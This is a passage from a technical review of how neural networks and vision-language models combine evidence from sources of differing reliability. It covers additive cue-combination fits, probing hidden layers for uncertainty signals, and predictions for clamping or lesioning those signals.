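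To test the rule, Barua and colleagues fitted the multipliers on conditions with at most one source degraded, then predicted the scores for new questions with both sources degraded. The table gives the share of variance explained (R²), averaged over the three sets of questions.

| Model | More confident source only | Sum, multipliers of 1 | Sum, fitted multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
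| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The fitted sum explains 0.22 to 0.35 more of the variance than following the more confident source does, and Barua and colleagues conclude that the models blend their evidence. But the comparison is somewhat unfair because the fitted sum has two adjustable numbers and the alternative has none. Without fitted multipliers, the sum's advantage falls to about 0.03 to 0.11, and the more confident source predicts better in three of the twelve combinations of model and question set.

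Other checks support the additive rule more strongly. A random forest given the same three scores could have learned to follow the more confident source, under any scaling, but it improved R² by at most 0.015 in a version of the test fitted to all 36 conditions. Adding a term that let the strength of one source change the influence of the other improved R² by at most 0.001. An additive rule is therefore close to the best available description of how the final score depends on the separate ones. Gemma3's lower figure may reflect a departure from this rule or noisier measurements.

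The multipliers also transferred to new kinds of damage. Barua and colleagues blacked out parts of the image and rewrote the passage so that it supported its answer less and less clearly. They remeasured the evidence from each damaged source but kept the multipliers from the blur and word-noise experiment. The R² of the resulting predictions was within 0.021 of the R² with newly fitted multipliers.

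### Reliability without an uncertainty variable

The formula has no term for the reliability of the image or the text. Blur lowers e_V because the model gains little evidence from an image it can barely read, so the text has more influence on the sum. The multipliers β_T and β_V describe a constant bias towards one kind of input, so they are not cue weights, which change with reliability.

The two tapes show how this can amount to correct weighting. Suppose the table can only be 100 or 105 cm long. With a variance of 1, the steel tape's reading of 100 cm gives log evidence of 5² / (2 × 1) = 12.5 for the shorter length. With a variance of 4, the cloth tape's reading of 105 cm gives 5² / (2 × 4), or about 3.1, for the longer one. The ratio is 4 to 1, the same as that of the cue weights, 0.8 and 0.2, so the two contributions can be added up without further information about the tapes.

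The models' behaviour therefore does not require a separate uncertainty variable to set the weights, for much the same reason that pulse counting did not, but it does not rule one out either. The formula starts from the evidence a model extracts from each source, and a model might extract less from a blurred image because an internal signal marks the image as unreliable. Such a signal would act before the sum, so e_V would already include its effect.

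The formula also shows whether a model follows the text because it gives text a higher multiplier or because the text supplies stronger evidence. Earlier researchers had described a "blind faith in text". On clean inputs, Barua and colleagues found that the text supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image for every model and question set. The passages stated their answers outright, while the models had to interpret the images. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash gave text a multiplier only 0.56 to 0.68 times that of images, yet Qwen3.5-4B still preferred the text answer on street scenes because the text evidence was so much stronger. Counting text answers alone would have wrongly suggested that the model was biased toward text.

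### Relative uncertainty and switching between layers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, found a similar pattern in six vision-language models by measuring uncertainty directly. They asked the models what colour a shape was. They varied the difficulty of the image over 14 levels by shrinking the shape, partly covering it and adding up to 70 other shapes. The text had three levels of difficulty, from "the square is blue" to a statement that the square was the same colour as a familiar object.

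Their measure is the entropy of the model's answer, which is zero when one word gets all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more words. They measured it with the text alone (H_T) and the image alone (H_V), and defined

relative uncertainty = 2(H_T − H_V) / (H_T + H_V)

With entropies of 0.5 for the text and 1.5 for the image, the text's relative uncertainty is −1, so the text is the less uncertain source. In all six models, the probability of following the text fell steadily as its relative uncertainty rose. Zhang and colleagues call the value at which a model follows each source half the time its balance point, and treat it as the model's inherent preference. The balance point was below zero for the Qwen models, so the text had to be clearly less uncertain than the image for them to follow it half the time.

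A ratio of entropies discards their absolute size, which the additive rule keeps. Entropies of 0.01 and 0.03 also give −1, although the model is then almost certain of both answers. When Zhang and colleagues split their data by total entropy, both halves showed the same falling curve, but the balance points were closer to zero in the more uncertain half. The balance points also varied considerably between datasets, which suggests they are not a fixed trait of a model.

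The two studies disagree about Qwen2.5-VL. Zhang and colleagues report that it has a stronger preference for images than Qwen2-VL does. Barua and colleagues fitted a larger multiplier for text than for images in the 3-billion-parameter version, and nearly equal multipliers in the 7-billion-parameter version. The disagreement could come from differences in the questions, since reading the colour of a shape is very different from reading an invoice. It could also arise because one study used entropy and the other used log-odds.

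Zhang and colleagues also converted the activity at each layer into a provisional answer and counted how often the leading answer switched between the text's and the image's. LLaVA-1.6-7B switched 1.43 times on average when the relative uncertainty was near its balance point and 0.71 times when one source was clearly easier. Contradictory wording alone did not cause this much switching. When the text described the colour of a different shape, the related LLaVA-1.5-7B switched only 0.35 times.

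Switching across layers is weak evidence for an uncertainty signal, although Zhang and colleagues interpret it as the mechanism behind the models' hesitation. An additive process with no representation of uncertainty would show the same pattern. Near the balance point, the two answers have almost equal scores, so a small change from one layer to the next can change which one leads. If one answer were far ahead, the same change would leave it in the lead.

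### When the source is clear but has a poor record

In all of these studies, unreliability was visible in the input itself, as blur, missing words or a wide interval. But a clear report can also come from a source that is often wrong. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested this case by giving 13 language models two conflicting reports, one from a source that had been right in 7 of 8 earlier cases and the other from a source that had been right in 4 of 8. They then swapped the two records. An ideal observer with no other information would always side with the source with the better record, so the swap should change every choice.

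OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol changed its choices by 100 percentage points after the swap. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B did not change its choices, even though it correctly identified the better source 99.5% of the time when asked directly. GPT-5.4 identified the better source every time, but its choices changed by only 6.3 points. In two other Qwen models, adding an explicit rule for weighing evidence increased the effect of the swap by 39 and 47 points. A model can therefore accurately report which source is more reliable without using that information to weight the sources.

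Models can also respond to the appearance of precision. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) simulated a group chat in which four sources disagreed about a number. They measured the weight on one source with the cue-conflict formula, using the average of the others as the second cue. Adding valid statistics to that source's description of its method increased its weight, and impossible statistics produced about 74% of that increase. One example was a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400, an error the models nearly always detected when they reviewed the claim on its own.

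### Training exposure and the form of the question

A model may ignore a reliable cue because it never needed that cue in training. Xie and Alanwar tested this with OpenVLA-OFT, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In one set of tasks, the same scene allowed ten different goals, so only the instruction identified the right one. When they swapped in the instruction for another goal, the robot carried it out 97% of the time. In a second set, the arrangement of objects had always predicted the task during training. There the robot did what the scene suggested in at least 97% of trials and followed the new instruction in at most 1%, even though the instruction was just as legible as in the first set.

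Training exposure did not fully determine the outcome. A second robot model, π0.5, followed the swapped instruction in 28% of trials in the second set, did the scene's usual task in 30%, and completed neither in 42%. Xie and Alanwar also retrained a version of OpenVLA on the first set of tasks, adding a coloured square to the corner of every image to identify the task. The robot still followed a conflicting instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% without the squares. Xie and Alanwar suggest that the model never learned the new cue because the instruction already identified the task. In both robot models, a cue's weight partly reflected how useful the cue had been in training, which can differ from how reliable it is at test time.

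The form of the answer also affects how a model appears to combine its sources. The log-odds that Barua and colleagues measured can shift gradually even if the model would give the same answer throughout. When their models reasoned before choosing between the two answers, the choice matched the sign of the log-odds in 75% to 82% of the cases where the models chose consistently. Xie and Alanwar's models had to state a number, and often copied one from the prompt. The graded blending in one study and the copying in the other may therefore be partly due to how each study measured the models' answers.

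In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a full list or as the number of heads and tails, followed by 16 new tosses. An ideal observer would treat the old evidence as 64 observations in either form and, ignoring the prior, give the new tosses a weight of 16 / (64 + 16) = 0.2. From how far the answers moved, Li and colleagues calculated that the models treated the list as worth 20 to 53 observations and the counts as worth 9 to 151, which puts the weight on the new tosses between about 0.1 and 0.64. The weight also depended on the question. Qwen3.5-397B treated the counts as worth 9 observations when predicting the number of heads in 100 tosses, but 25 when giving the probability of heads on the next toss.

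When three of the models reasoned in writing before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The old evidence then counted as much as 58 to 67 observations in either form. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong total, so the weight depended on its written count rather than on the actual tosses.

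## Whether uncertainty can be read from hidden activity

Researchers usually look for an uncertainty signal with a probe, a small model trained to read a quantity from a network's hidden activity, because the network's answers can't show whether it has such a signal. They run the network on many inputs, record its hidden activity and train the probe to predict, for example, the variance of the posterior. They then test the probe's predictions on new inputs.

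Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, call the property that such a test measures sensitivity, and define it as

sensitivity = I / H

Here H is the entropy of the quantity, and I is the average reduction in that entropy once the activity is known. Suppose half the trials are reliable and half unreliable, so H is 1 bit. If a probe leaves an average of 0.2 bits of doubt about the trial type, the sensitivity is at least 0.8, and possibly higher because a better probe might extract more. A probe can therefore show that the information is present, but it may fail simply because it is a poor probe.

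### What a copy of the input already contains

A hidden layer gets all its information about the stimulus from the input, and Pohl and colleagues note that this information can only stay the same or decrease on the way to the layer. A successful probe therefore shows that the layer has kept the information about uncertainty, but not that the layer has computed anything.

Suppose the input neurons have a tuning width of 3, so that 30 spikes give a posterior variance of 9/30 = 0.3 and 6 spikes give 9/6 = 1.5. If the hidden layer merely copies the spikes, a probe can recover the variance exactly by dividing 9 by the spike count. All of the computation then happens in the probe, which is the readout fallacy that Kalburge and Lengyel warn against.

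Uncertainty may be decodable even from an untrained hidden layer. Orhan and Ma point out that a small number of random projections can preserve much of the information in an input, so they expect posterior widths to be decodable from hidden layers quite generally. Yet in cue combination, their networks with random hidden layers made errors more than twice the ideal. A probe can probably decode uncertainty from a layer that is still of little use to the output unit that follows it.

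Some researchers therefore allow only linear probes, which can do no more than a single downstream unit could by adding up its inputs. This test is stricter, but its result can depend on how the researcher expresses the quantity. In the spike-count example, the precision is the number of spikes divided by 9, a linear function of the activity, while the variance is 9 divided by the number of spikes, which is nonlinear. A copying layer would pass a linear test for precision and fail one for variance, although the two contain the same information.

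Even a perfect probe of the posterior's width would not reveal what sets the cue weights, because the width depends on the total number of spikes and the weights depend on how those spikes divide between the two populations. With 25 spikes from one population and 5 from the other, the ideal weights are 0.83 and 0.17. With 15 spikes from each, both are 0.5. The posterior variance is 0.3 in both cases, so a signal that tracked only this variance could not set the weights. It would be useful later, when the network combines its estimate with something else.

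### A frozen layer and a third cue

Orhan and Ma built such a later stage. They first trained a network on two cues, as in their main experiment. They then froze its hidden layer, connected it to a larger network with a third input population, and trained the rest of the larger network to combine all three cues. Information about the first two cues could reach the answer only through the frozen layer.

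Suppose the first two cues together give an estimate of 10, and the third indicates 16 with a variance of 2. If the posterior from the first two cues has a variance of 1, the third cue should get a weight of 1/3, and the answer should be 12. If that posterior has a variance of 4, the third cue should get a weight of 2/3, and the answer should be 14. If the frozen layer kept only the estimate of 10, its activity would be the same in both cases, so the larger network could not produce the correct answer in both.

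The larger networks came close to the ideal, so the frozen layers had kept most of the information about posterior width. The test also worked when the frozen layer came from a network trained on the eye-and-head task, where the ideal answer doesn't depend on reliability if the priors are flat. That result counts slightly against the idea that networks learn to represent uncertainty because they need it.

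Kalburge and Lengyel point out that the larger network would do just as well if the frozen layer only copied its inputs, because the newly trained part could then compute the posterior width itself. The three-cue test is a probe with a behavioural output. It shows that posterior width is available to a network trained to use it, but the original two-cue network never had to use it.

### Fewer active units at higher gain

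Orhan and Ma also examined how the hidden layer carried the width. In tasks such as cue combination, multiplying all the input activity by the same factor should leave the answer roughly unchanged. But the output unit takes a weighted sum of the hidden activity, so if doubling the gain doubled the activity of every hidden unit, an answer of 11 would become 22 (ignoring any constant term). The trained hidden layer's overall effect on the output must therefore stay steady as the gain changes.

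The solution relies on rectification, which silences a hidden unit whenever its weighted inputs plus a fixed bias come to less than zero. In Orhan and Ma's simplified model, the totals before rectification follow a Gaussian distribution across units, with

mean = g × m + b

variance = g² × s² + d²

where g is the gain, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the summed input at a gain of 1, and b and d are the mean and standard deviation of the biases. They searched numerically for the values that kept the average hidden response as constant as possible over a range of gains. The best solution had a negative mean input, a positive mean bias and a wide spread of biases.

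For example, suppose m = −1, b = 2, and s = d = 1. At a gain of 2, the totals have a mean of 0 and a variance of 5, so half the units are active. At a gain of 4, the mean falls to −2 and the variance rises to 17, so only about 31% of the units are active, but their average response rises from about 1.8 to 2.7. Higher reliability therefore makes activity sparser but hardly changes the average over all units, including the silent ones, which goes from 0.89 to 0.83.

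Input activity is never negative, so the mean input to the hidden units can be negative only if the average connection into the hidden layer is negative. Orhan and Ma found negative average connections and positive biases in a network trained on the eye-and-head task. They measured the sparsity of hidden activity by kurtosis, which is high when a few units respond much more strongly than the rest. Across trials, sparsity had a correlation of 0.81 with mean input activity, while mean hidden activity had a correlation of only 0.09 with it.

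The pattern reversed in tasks where the ideal signal to the output unit grows with gain. For example, when a network judges whether two cues come from the same source, more reliable cues should make its judgement more decisive. In networks trained on this task, higher gain raised mean hidden activity, and sparsity changed little.

The sparsity code also depends on the linear readout. When Orhan and Ma divided the output by the total hidden activity, a general rise in that activity no longer affected the answer. Nothing in training then kept the activity steady, and posterior precision appeared in the mean activity instead of its sparsity. A referee in the Nature Communications peer review file asked whether this left the analysis with little meaning, since nobody knows the right decoder. Orhan and Ma replied that the result was conditional on a linear readout, an assumption many neuroscientists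 make.

That reply is reasonable for an artificial network, whose readout is known, but weaker for a brain. The dependence also suggests that sparsity is a by-product of keeping the answer stable. The output unit adds up the active hidden units, and no part of the network measures how many there are.

Orhan and Ma analyzed sparsity only for inputs whose reliability depended purely on gain. More reliable inputs were therefore also more active, so sparsity may have followed the amount of input rather than the uncertainty. The motion-coherence version of the task could separate the two, because its average spike count is the same at every level of reliability.

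### Controls that copy or compress

The 2025 reanalysis by Kalburge and Lengyel used networks of the same size and design, and added two control networks. In one, the hidden layer copied the inputs. In the other, they built the hidden activity as a population code for the correct posterior. In both controls, they trained only the output connections.

They then applied two kinds of probe to every network. With the posterior probe, they tried to recover the whole posterior, divided into 210 bins for cue combination. With the input probe, they tried to reconstruct the activity of the input neurons. They reasoned that if a layer has computed a posterior, the posterior probe should succeed and the input probe should fail.

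Many inputs lead to the same posterior. For example, two spikes from a neuron tuned to 10 indicate the same value, with the same certainty, as one spike each from neurons tuned to 9 and 11. A layer that encoded only the posterior would respond identically to both patterns, so a probe for the input could not tell them apart, whereas a layer that copied its input would keep them distinct.

The population-code control passed both parts of this test. The posterior could be recovered well from the trained networks, but they compressed their inputs barely more than the copying control did. An earlier conference paper from the same project, *Probabilistic representations fail to emerge in task-optimized neural networks* (2025), reports the same pattern for three sizes of initial connection weights. With small initial weights, networks learning the eye-and-head task compressed their inputs somewhat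 at first, then lost this compression as the posterior became easier to decode.

Kalburge and Lengyel also trained networks only at gains of 0.25 and 0.5 and tested them at gains up to 1.25. The estimates got only mildly worse. In cue combination, a probe could at first recover the posterior well from the hidden layer, but the layer gradually lost information about the posterior's width during training. By the end, the probe did about as well as a hypothetical decoder that knows the correct mean on every trial but always gives the posterior the same width. A network can therefore estimate well at new gains even when a powerful probe can't recover the uncertainty of each estimate from its hidden layer.

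Their reference line for the fixed-width decoder seems slightly too easy to beat. If the true posterior variance is 1 on half the trials and 4 on the other half, their formula gives a fixed variance of 2 / (1/1 + 1/4) = 1.6, whereas the loss function they used to train the probes favours the ordinary average, 2.5. Correcting the line would not make the extrapolating networks look better, but it could reduce the margin by which other networks beat it.

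Training did not reliably make uncertainty easier to read either. The conference paper compares linear and nonlinear probes of posterior variance. Networks with large initial weights moved somewhat towards a linear code, but networks with small initial weights did not consistently improve on the copying control. The later paper makes the same comparison for the full posterior. In cue combination, a linear probe works even on the copied inputs, because each spike adds a fixed term to the log posterior. In the eye-and-head task, the trained networks had a more linear code than the copying control, but the gap between linear and nonlinear probes was not significantly smaller than in untrained networks.

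Limiting the number of hidden units did not make the networks learn a compact code. Four numbers are enough to summarize the inputs in cue combination, but when Kalburge and Lengyel reduced the hidden layer from 200 units towards 6, the networks' estimates became considerably worse. This evidence is less convincing because a handful of rectified units may be too few to approximate the necessary division, whatever code they use.

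Requiring a network to discard its input is also demanding, because training did not reward it and information that is useless for one task may be useful for another. Kalburge and Lengyel allow for this with a weaker standard that lets a layer keep other information if a linear readout can isolate the posterior, but the networks did not consistently meet it in the harder tasks. Still, a layer could keep every input spike and also contain a few units that control the cue weights. The reanalysis undermines the claim that the hidden layer is a code for the posterior, but it leaves open whether some part of the layer acts as an uncertainty signal.

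### Estimates that change over time

Sequential tasks seem more likely to produce such a signal, because the network has to carry its uncertainty forward. Kalburge and Lengyel trained recurrent networks with 13 hidden units to track a changing quantity over 40 noisy observations. The noise variance, which the network did not receive as input, was between 0.25 and 1.25 and stayed constant within a sequence. The copying control kept the last 13 observations, which were enough to match the full Kalman filter almost exactly.

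The trained networks tracked the quantity accurately, but the posterior was considerably harder to decode from them than from either control. Decoding it also became harder during training. The networks discarded some information about older observations, though much less than an ideal filter would. Even with 5 hidden units, too few for copying to work well, they carried no more information about uncertainty than the copying control.

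This is only weak evidence against Orhan and Ma's argument that accurate tracking requires a trace of uncertainty, because the networks could do this task almost as well without one. In the steady state, the ideal learning rate ranges from about 0.71 at the lowest noise level to 0.38 at the highest. A fixed learning rate of 0.5 would give a root mean squared error only about 3% above that of a Kalman filter given the noise level, averaged over the five levels used. In Orhan and Ma's version, the input gain changed at random at every step, so the uncertainty of the running estimate varied much more within a sequence. The probes should be repeated on networks trained that way before concluding that accurate tracking doesn't require an uncertainty signal.

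### Probing a transformer for the noise level

*How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions* (2023) describes linear probes of transformers that learn a regression from their prompts. The probes used 12 hidden states from each of 2,560 prompts, with the raw inputs as a control. If a probe does much better on a hidden layer than on the raw inputs, the transformer has made the quantity being probed easier to read.

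For the noise level, this control would be too easy to beat. If two examples have the same input, the output pairs (2, 6) and (6, 2) are equally scattered, and the pair (4, 4) has no scatter. A linear probe's reading for (4, 4) is always the average of its readings for the other two pairs, so it can't give both scattered pairs a higher reading. A hidden layer that only squared the outputs would do better, even if it never separated the noise from the slope of the function. A fairer control would give the probe the residuals from a least squares fit, or apply it to an untrained transformer.

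Probing the linear transformers that Vladymyrov and colleagues studied would add little, because the quantity that adjusts the prediction for noise is already explicit in the equations.

### When activity counts as a representation of uncertainty

Walker and colleagues list four criteria neuroscientists use when they say that activity represents something. Both sets of experiments on small networks leave some of these criteria untested.

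| Criterion | Requirement for uncertainty | Orhan and Ma | Kalburge and Lengyel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Activity varies with uncertainty | Met | Met after training on all gains, but weak in recurrent networks |
| Specificity | It still varies when a related feature, such as total input, is fixed | Not tested | Not tested directly |
| Invariance | It doesn't vary with other features when uncertainty is fixed | Not tested | Failed, because the inputs remained decodable |
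| Functionality | It affects behaviour | Shown only for a newly trained network | Not tested |

The terms have shifted since that list appeared. Pohl and colleagues now use "specificity" to mean the share of variation in the activity that the quantity explains. A copying layer has low specificity in this sense, despite its high sensitivity, because most of the variation in its activity reflects the stimulus value and chance differences in spiking.

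The most obvious gap in the evidence for Orhan and Ma's sparsity code is specificity in the older sense. An experimenter could test this by changing coherence instead of gain, or by changing the prior. With a tuning width of 3, three spikes give a posterior variance of 3 under a flat prior, but 2.25 under a Gaussian prior with a variance of 9. A network trained with both priors, and told which one applies, could receive the same spikes in the two cases. If sparsity followed only the amount of spiking input, it would be the same in both.

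Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024), in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, argue that under loose definitions every representation counts as probabilistic. A neuron that fires in proportion to a car's speed gives an ideal observer enough evidence to infer a distribution over speeds, but that doesn't mean the neuron represents one. They propose that probabilistic activity must encode uncertainty whatever its source, so low gain and low coherence should have the same effect if they leave the observer equally uncertain. It must also make new tasks easier to learn than a non-probabilistic code would.

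The three-cue task comes close to testing the requirement about learning, but Orhan and Ma compared only the larger network's performance with the ideal. They did not compare how quickly it learned with how quickly a network given copied inputs learned. If the frozen layer allowed the new network to learn from a tenth as many examples, that would be evidence that the layer's computation was useful, even if both networks eventually performed equally well.

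Functionality, or whether the network uses the uncertainty signal, is harder to test by observation. Walker and colleagues describe a test for brains that holds the stimulus fixed and checks whether uncertainty decoded from neural activity still predicts behaviour. The test works because neurons respond differently each time the same image is shown. A feedforward network with no internal noise always produces the same hidden activity and answer from the same input, so neither varies and there is nothing to correlate.

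A decoded signal might predict the cue weights perfectly across inputs without affecting them, because the inputs could drive both. Pohl and colleagues describe a similar case in which activity spills over into a brain area that plays no part in the task. The spillover activity contains information about the stimulus and predicts the behaviour, but does not cause it.

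## What lesioning or clamping an uncertainty signal should change

Probes do not show whether a network uses the reliability information in its hidden layer. An experimenter can test this by changing the suspected signal while keeping both cues the same, but must first predict how the network's answers should change if the signal sets the cue weights.

### Clamping one of two variance signals

Suppose a network computes its cue weights from two internal signals, u1 and u2, which normally equal the noise variances of the two cues. With a flat prior, the weight on cue 1 is

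w1 = u2 / (u1 + u2)

which is the two-cue formula rearranged. The experimenter now clamps u1 at 4. If cue 2 also has a variance of 4, the weight on cue 1 is 4/8 = 0.5. If cue 2's variance drops to 1, the weight falls to 1/5 = 0.2, as it would in an intact network whose first cue really had a variance of 4. But changes in cue 1's own variance no longer have any effect. When that variance drops from 4 to 1 and cue 2's stays at 4, the ideal weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8, while the clamped network's weight stays at 0.5.

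Clamping both signals should keep the weights constant across noise levels. The experimenter can also clamp only u1, at different values, with the same input each time. If u2 is 4, clamping u1 at 1, 4 and 16 should give the first cue weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the ideal weights for a cue with those variances. A smaller change in weight would suggest that the signal carries only part of the adjustment.

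The answer should change only when the cues disagree. If the steel tape reads 100 cm and the cloth tape reads 105 cm, clamping the steel tape's variance signal at 4 raises the answer from 101 to 102.5 cm. If the cloth tape reads 95 cm instead, the same clamp lowers the answer from 99 to 97.5 cm. If both tapes read 100 cm, the answer stays at 100 cm. An intervention that changes the answer when the cues agree has affected something besides the weights.

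With a flat prior, estimates from a single cue should not change either, because the best estimate is the reading itself. This check fails under an informative prior. With a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 12 and a reading of 10, the estimate is 7.5 if u1 is 4, but 5 if the experimenter clamps u1 at 12. The experimenter also has to clamp the signal for the cue that is present. Clamping the signal for a missing cue at 4 could make the network include in its average whatever value the empty input produces.

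Doubling both signals should not change the weights, since they depend only on the ratio of the signals. If the network also outputs an uncertainty estimate based on these signals, the estimated variance for the two tapes should double, from 0.8 to 1.6.

In a sequential task, the signal to clamp is P, the variance of the running estimate. Suppose the quantity being estimated is constant, the observations have a variance of 4, and P has fallen to 1. The next three learning rates should be 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7. If the experimenter sets P to 4 once and then releases it, the learning rates should be 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, because later updates start from the false value. If the experimenter holds P at 4 throughout, the learning rate should stay at 1/2, but it should still rise to 4/5 if the observation variance drops to 1.

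### Telling a clamp from other damage

Many interventions make a network's answers worse, so a rise in error is weak evidence about what a signal does. Clamping the steel tape's signal at 4 raises the variance of the answers from 0.8 to 1.25, but adding noise with a variance of 0.45 to every answer has the same effect. The pattern of cue weights is more specific evidence. The table gives the predicted weight on cue 1 for three pairs of true cue variances.

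| Intervention | Variances 1 and 4 | Variances 4 and 4 | Variances 4 and 1 | Estimate from cue 1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Normal |
| Clamp u1 at 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Unchanged |
| Clamp u1 and u2 at 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Unchanged |
| Add 3 to u1 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.13 | Unchanged |
| Delete cue 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Lost |
| Delete a signal used only for reports | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Unchanged |
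| Add general noise to the answers | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Same on average, but noisier |

Adding a constant to u1, a simple form of steering, lowers the weight on cue 1, but the weight still responds to that cue's variance. Steering can therefore show that a signal influences the weights, but showing how much of the normal adjustment depends on that signal requires a clamp.

A probe might decode a signal used only for reports just as well as one that sets the weights, but clamping distinguishes the two. If the network uses u1 for both purposes, clamping it at 4 when the true variances are 1 and 4 should lower the weight on the first cue from 0.8 to 0.5 and raise the reported variance from 0.8 to 2. If only the report changes, the network does not use that signal to combine the cues.

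### Clamping the noise signal in a linear transformer

The effect of a clamp can be calculated exactly for one transformer, a two-layer linear construction by Vladymyrov and colleagues. In the linear transformers they studied, λ is the sum of the squared outputs in a layer, and it shrinks the prediction when the examples are noisy. The figures below are calculated from the construction's equations, and nobody has reported them as experimental results.

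Suppose each coefficient has a prior variance of 1 and the noise variance v is either 1 or 9, equally often. In the limit of many examples, with inputs scaled as in their theorem, the unshrunk estimate of a coefficient equals its true value plus noise of variance v. If the network multiplies this estimate by m, the average squared error is

(1 − m)² + m²v

The first term is the error from shrinking the true coefficient, and the second is the noise that remains. The ideal multipliers, 0.5 for v = 1 and 0.1 for v = 9, give errors of 0.50 and 0.90. The network produces both because λ approaches nv, where n is the number of examples, and its multiplier is

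m = 0.55 − 0.05 × λ/n

Clamping λ at the midpoint, 5n, gives a multiplier of 0.3 for every prompt. The error rises from 0.50 to 0.58 on the cleaner prompts and from 0.90 to 1.30 on the noisier ones. On the noisier prompts, the clamped network does worse than a network that ignores the examples and always estimates 0, which would have an error of 1.00.

| Value of λ in the second layer | Multipliers for v = 1 and v = 9 | Error for v = 1 | Error for v = 9 | Average error |
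|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.50 and 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Clamped at 5n | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.58 | 1.30 | 0.94 |
| Clamped at 7.67n | 0.17 and 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Set to zero | 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.51 | 2.93 | 1.72 |
| Swapped between noise levels | 0.10 and 0.50 | 0.82 | 2.50 | 1.66 |

The best constant for λ is about 7.67n, not the midpoint. It gives a multiplier of 1/6, the same as ridge regression with a constant noise variance of 5, and an average error of 0.83. Losing the information about noise therefore raises the error by at least 0.13. The midpoint clamp raises it by 0.24, and the difference comes from a poor choice of constant. Setting λ to zero hardly affects the cleaner prompts, so an experimenter who tested only those might conclude that λ does nothing.

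The results would be less clean in a real network. With 20 examples, λ also depends on how steep the function is, so clamping it removes the response to steepness as well as to noise. Trained two-layer networks also adapt poorly to noise, so the experiment is better suited to a deeper network, with λ clamped in every layer that uses it. The clamp would still test only shrinkage, not the relative influence of the examples.

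### When total activity is the signal

The pulse-counting scheme has no u1 to clamp, but the experimenter can equalize the weights by scaling each population's activity. One population fires 25 spikes centred on 10 and the other fires 5 centred on 16, so the average over all 30 is 11. Multiplying the first population's activity by 0.6 and the second's by 3 brings both totals to 15, and the average becomes (15 × 10 + 15 × 16) / 30 = 13.

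This is a good clamp in some ways. Multiplying every neuron's activity by the same factor leaves the centre unchanged, so each population alone still indicates 10 or 16. It also separates apparent from real reliability. With a tuning width of 3, the second population's estimate still has a variance of 9/5 = 1.8, because it comes from five real spikes, but its new total implies a variance of 9/15 = 0.6.

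Total activity is made up of many separate responses, so an experimenter can reach the same total in different ways. Spirtes and Scheines's *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* illustrates this problem with a hypothetical case in which one kind of cholesterol causes heart disease and another prevents it. At a medium level of total cholesterol, the probability of heart disease is 0.1 or 0.8, depending on which kind is high. "Set total cholesterol to medium" could therefore mean different interventions, and the result of a trial would depend on the diet or drug the researchers used.

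The same ambiguity arises with the spikes. Instead of tripling the second population's activity, the experimenter could add ten spikes spread evenly around 0. Each population would again have 15 spikes, but the estimate would be (150 + 80) / 30, or about 7.7, instead of 13. The second population alone would indicate 5.3 instead of 16, so the single-cue check would reveal the problem.

So proportional rescaling counts as clamping reliability, but it can't show that the network has a separate uncertainty signal, because the pulse-counting calculation has no such signal and gives exactly the same result. Better evidence would be a change to the hidden layer that shifts the cue weights but not the single-cue estimates, with both input populations left alone. If no such change exists, the network may have no uncertainty signal apart from the activity that carries its estimates.

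### Zero and the average are both particular values

Lesioning a signal usually means setting its activity to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is not a neutral value for a network. If u1 encodes variance, setting it to zero makes cue 1 appear noiseless and raises the cue's weight to 1, whereas if u1 encodes precision, the same lesion makes cue 1 appear uninformative and lowers its weight to 0. An experimenter who expected the lesion to remove the influence of reliability would instead see a large change in weight, with the direction depending on which quantity u1 encodes.

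The usual alternative to zeroing a signal is to replace it with its average over many inputs. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) divides a component's activity into a constant average and a deviation that depends on the input. Zeroing removes both, while mean replacement removes only the deviation. Mean replacement is therefore a better test of whether trial-to-trial changes in a signal matter.

Replacing an uncertainty signal with its mean doesn't give a neutral weight. Suppose cue 1 has a variance of 1 on half the trials and 16 on the rest, and cue 2 always has a variance of 4. The ideal weights on cue 1 are 0.8 and 0.2, which average 0.5. If the network stores variance, the mean for cue 1 is 8.5 and mean replacement gives a weight of 0.32. If it stores precision, the mean is about 0.53 and the weight is 0.68. The experimenter should therefore look mainly at whether the weight still changes with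 cue 1's variance, and less at its value.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They compare two inputs that differ in the property of interest and define

dose = 2(m − c) / Δ

where c is the replacement value, m is the midpoint of the two natural values and Δ is the other input's value minus this one's. A dose of 1 leaves the signal as it was, 0 puts it halfway, and −1 gives it the other input's value. For a trial with u1 = 1 and a partner with u1 = 4, zeroing gives a dose of 2 × 2.5 / 3, or about 1.67. The lesion has exaggerated the signal instead of removing it. On the partner trial, the dose is −1.67, which is further than a full swap. Zeroing and mean replacement both leave the dose to the data, so it can differ from one pair of inputs to the next.

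An intervention's effects on the rest of the network also matter. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which studies how much of a neural wiring diagram a task needs, distinguishes clamping a neuron's state, blocking its outgoing connections and deleting it. In a recurrent network, a neuron with blocked outputs still receives input and keeps changing, so its activity can affect later answers if the experimenter unblocks it. Clamping prevents these changes by holding the neuron's state fixed.

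### Combinations that never occur naturally

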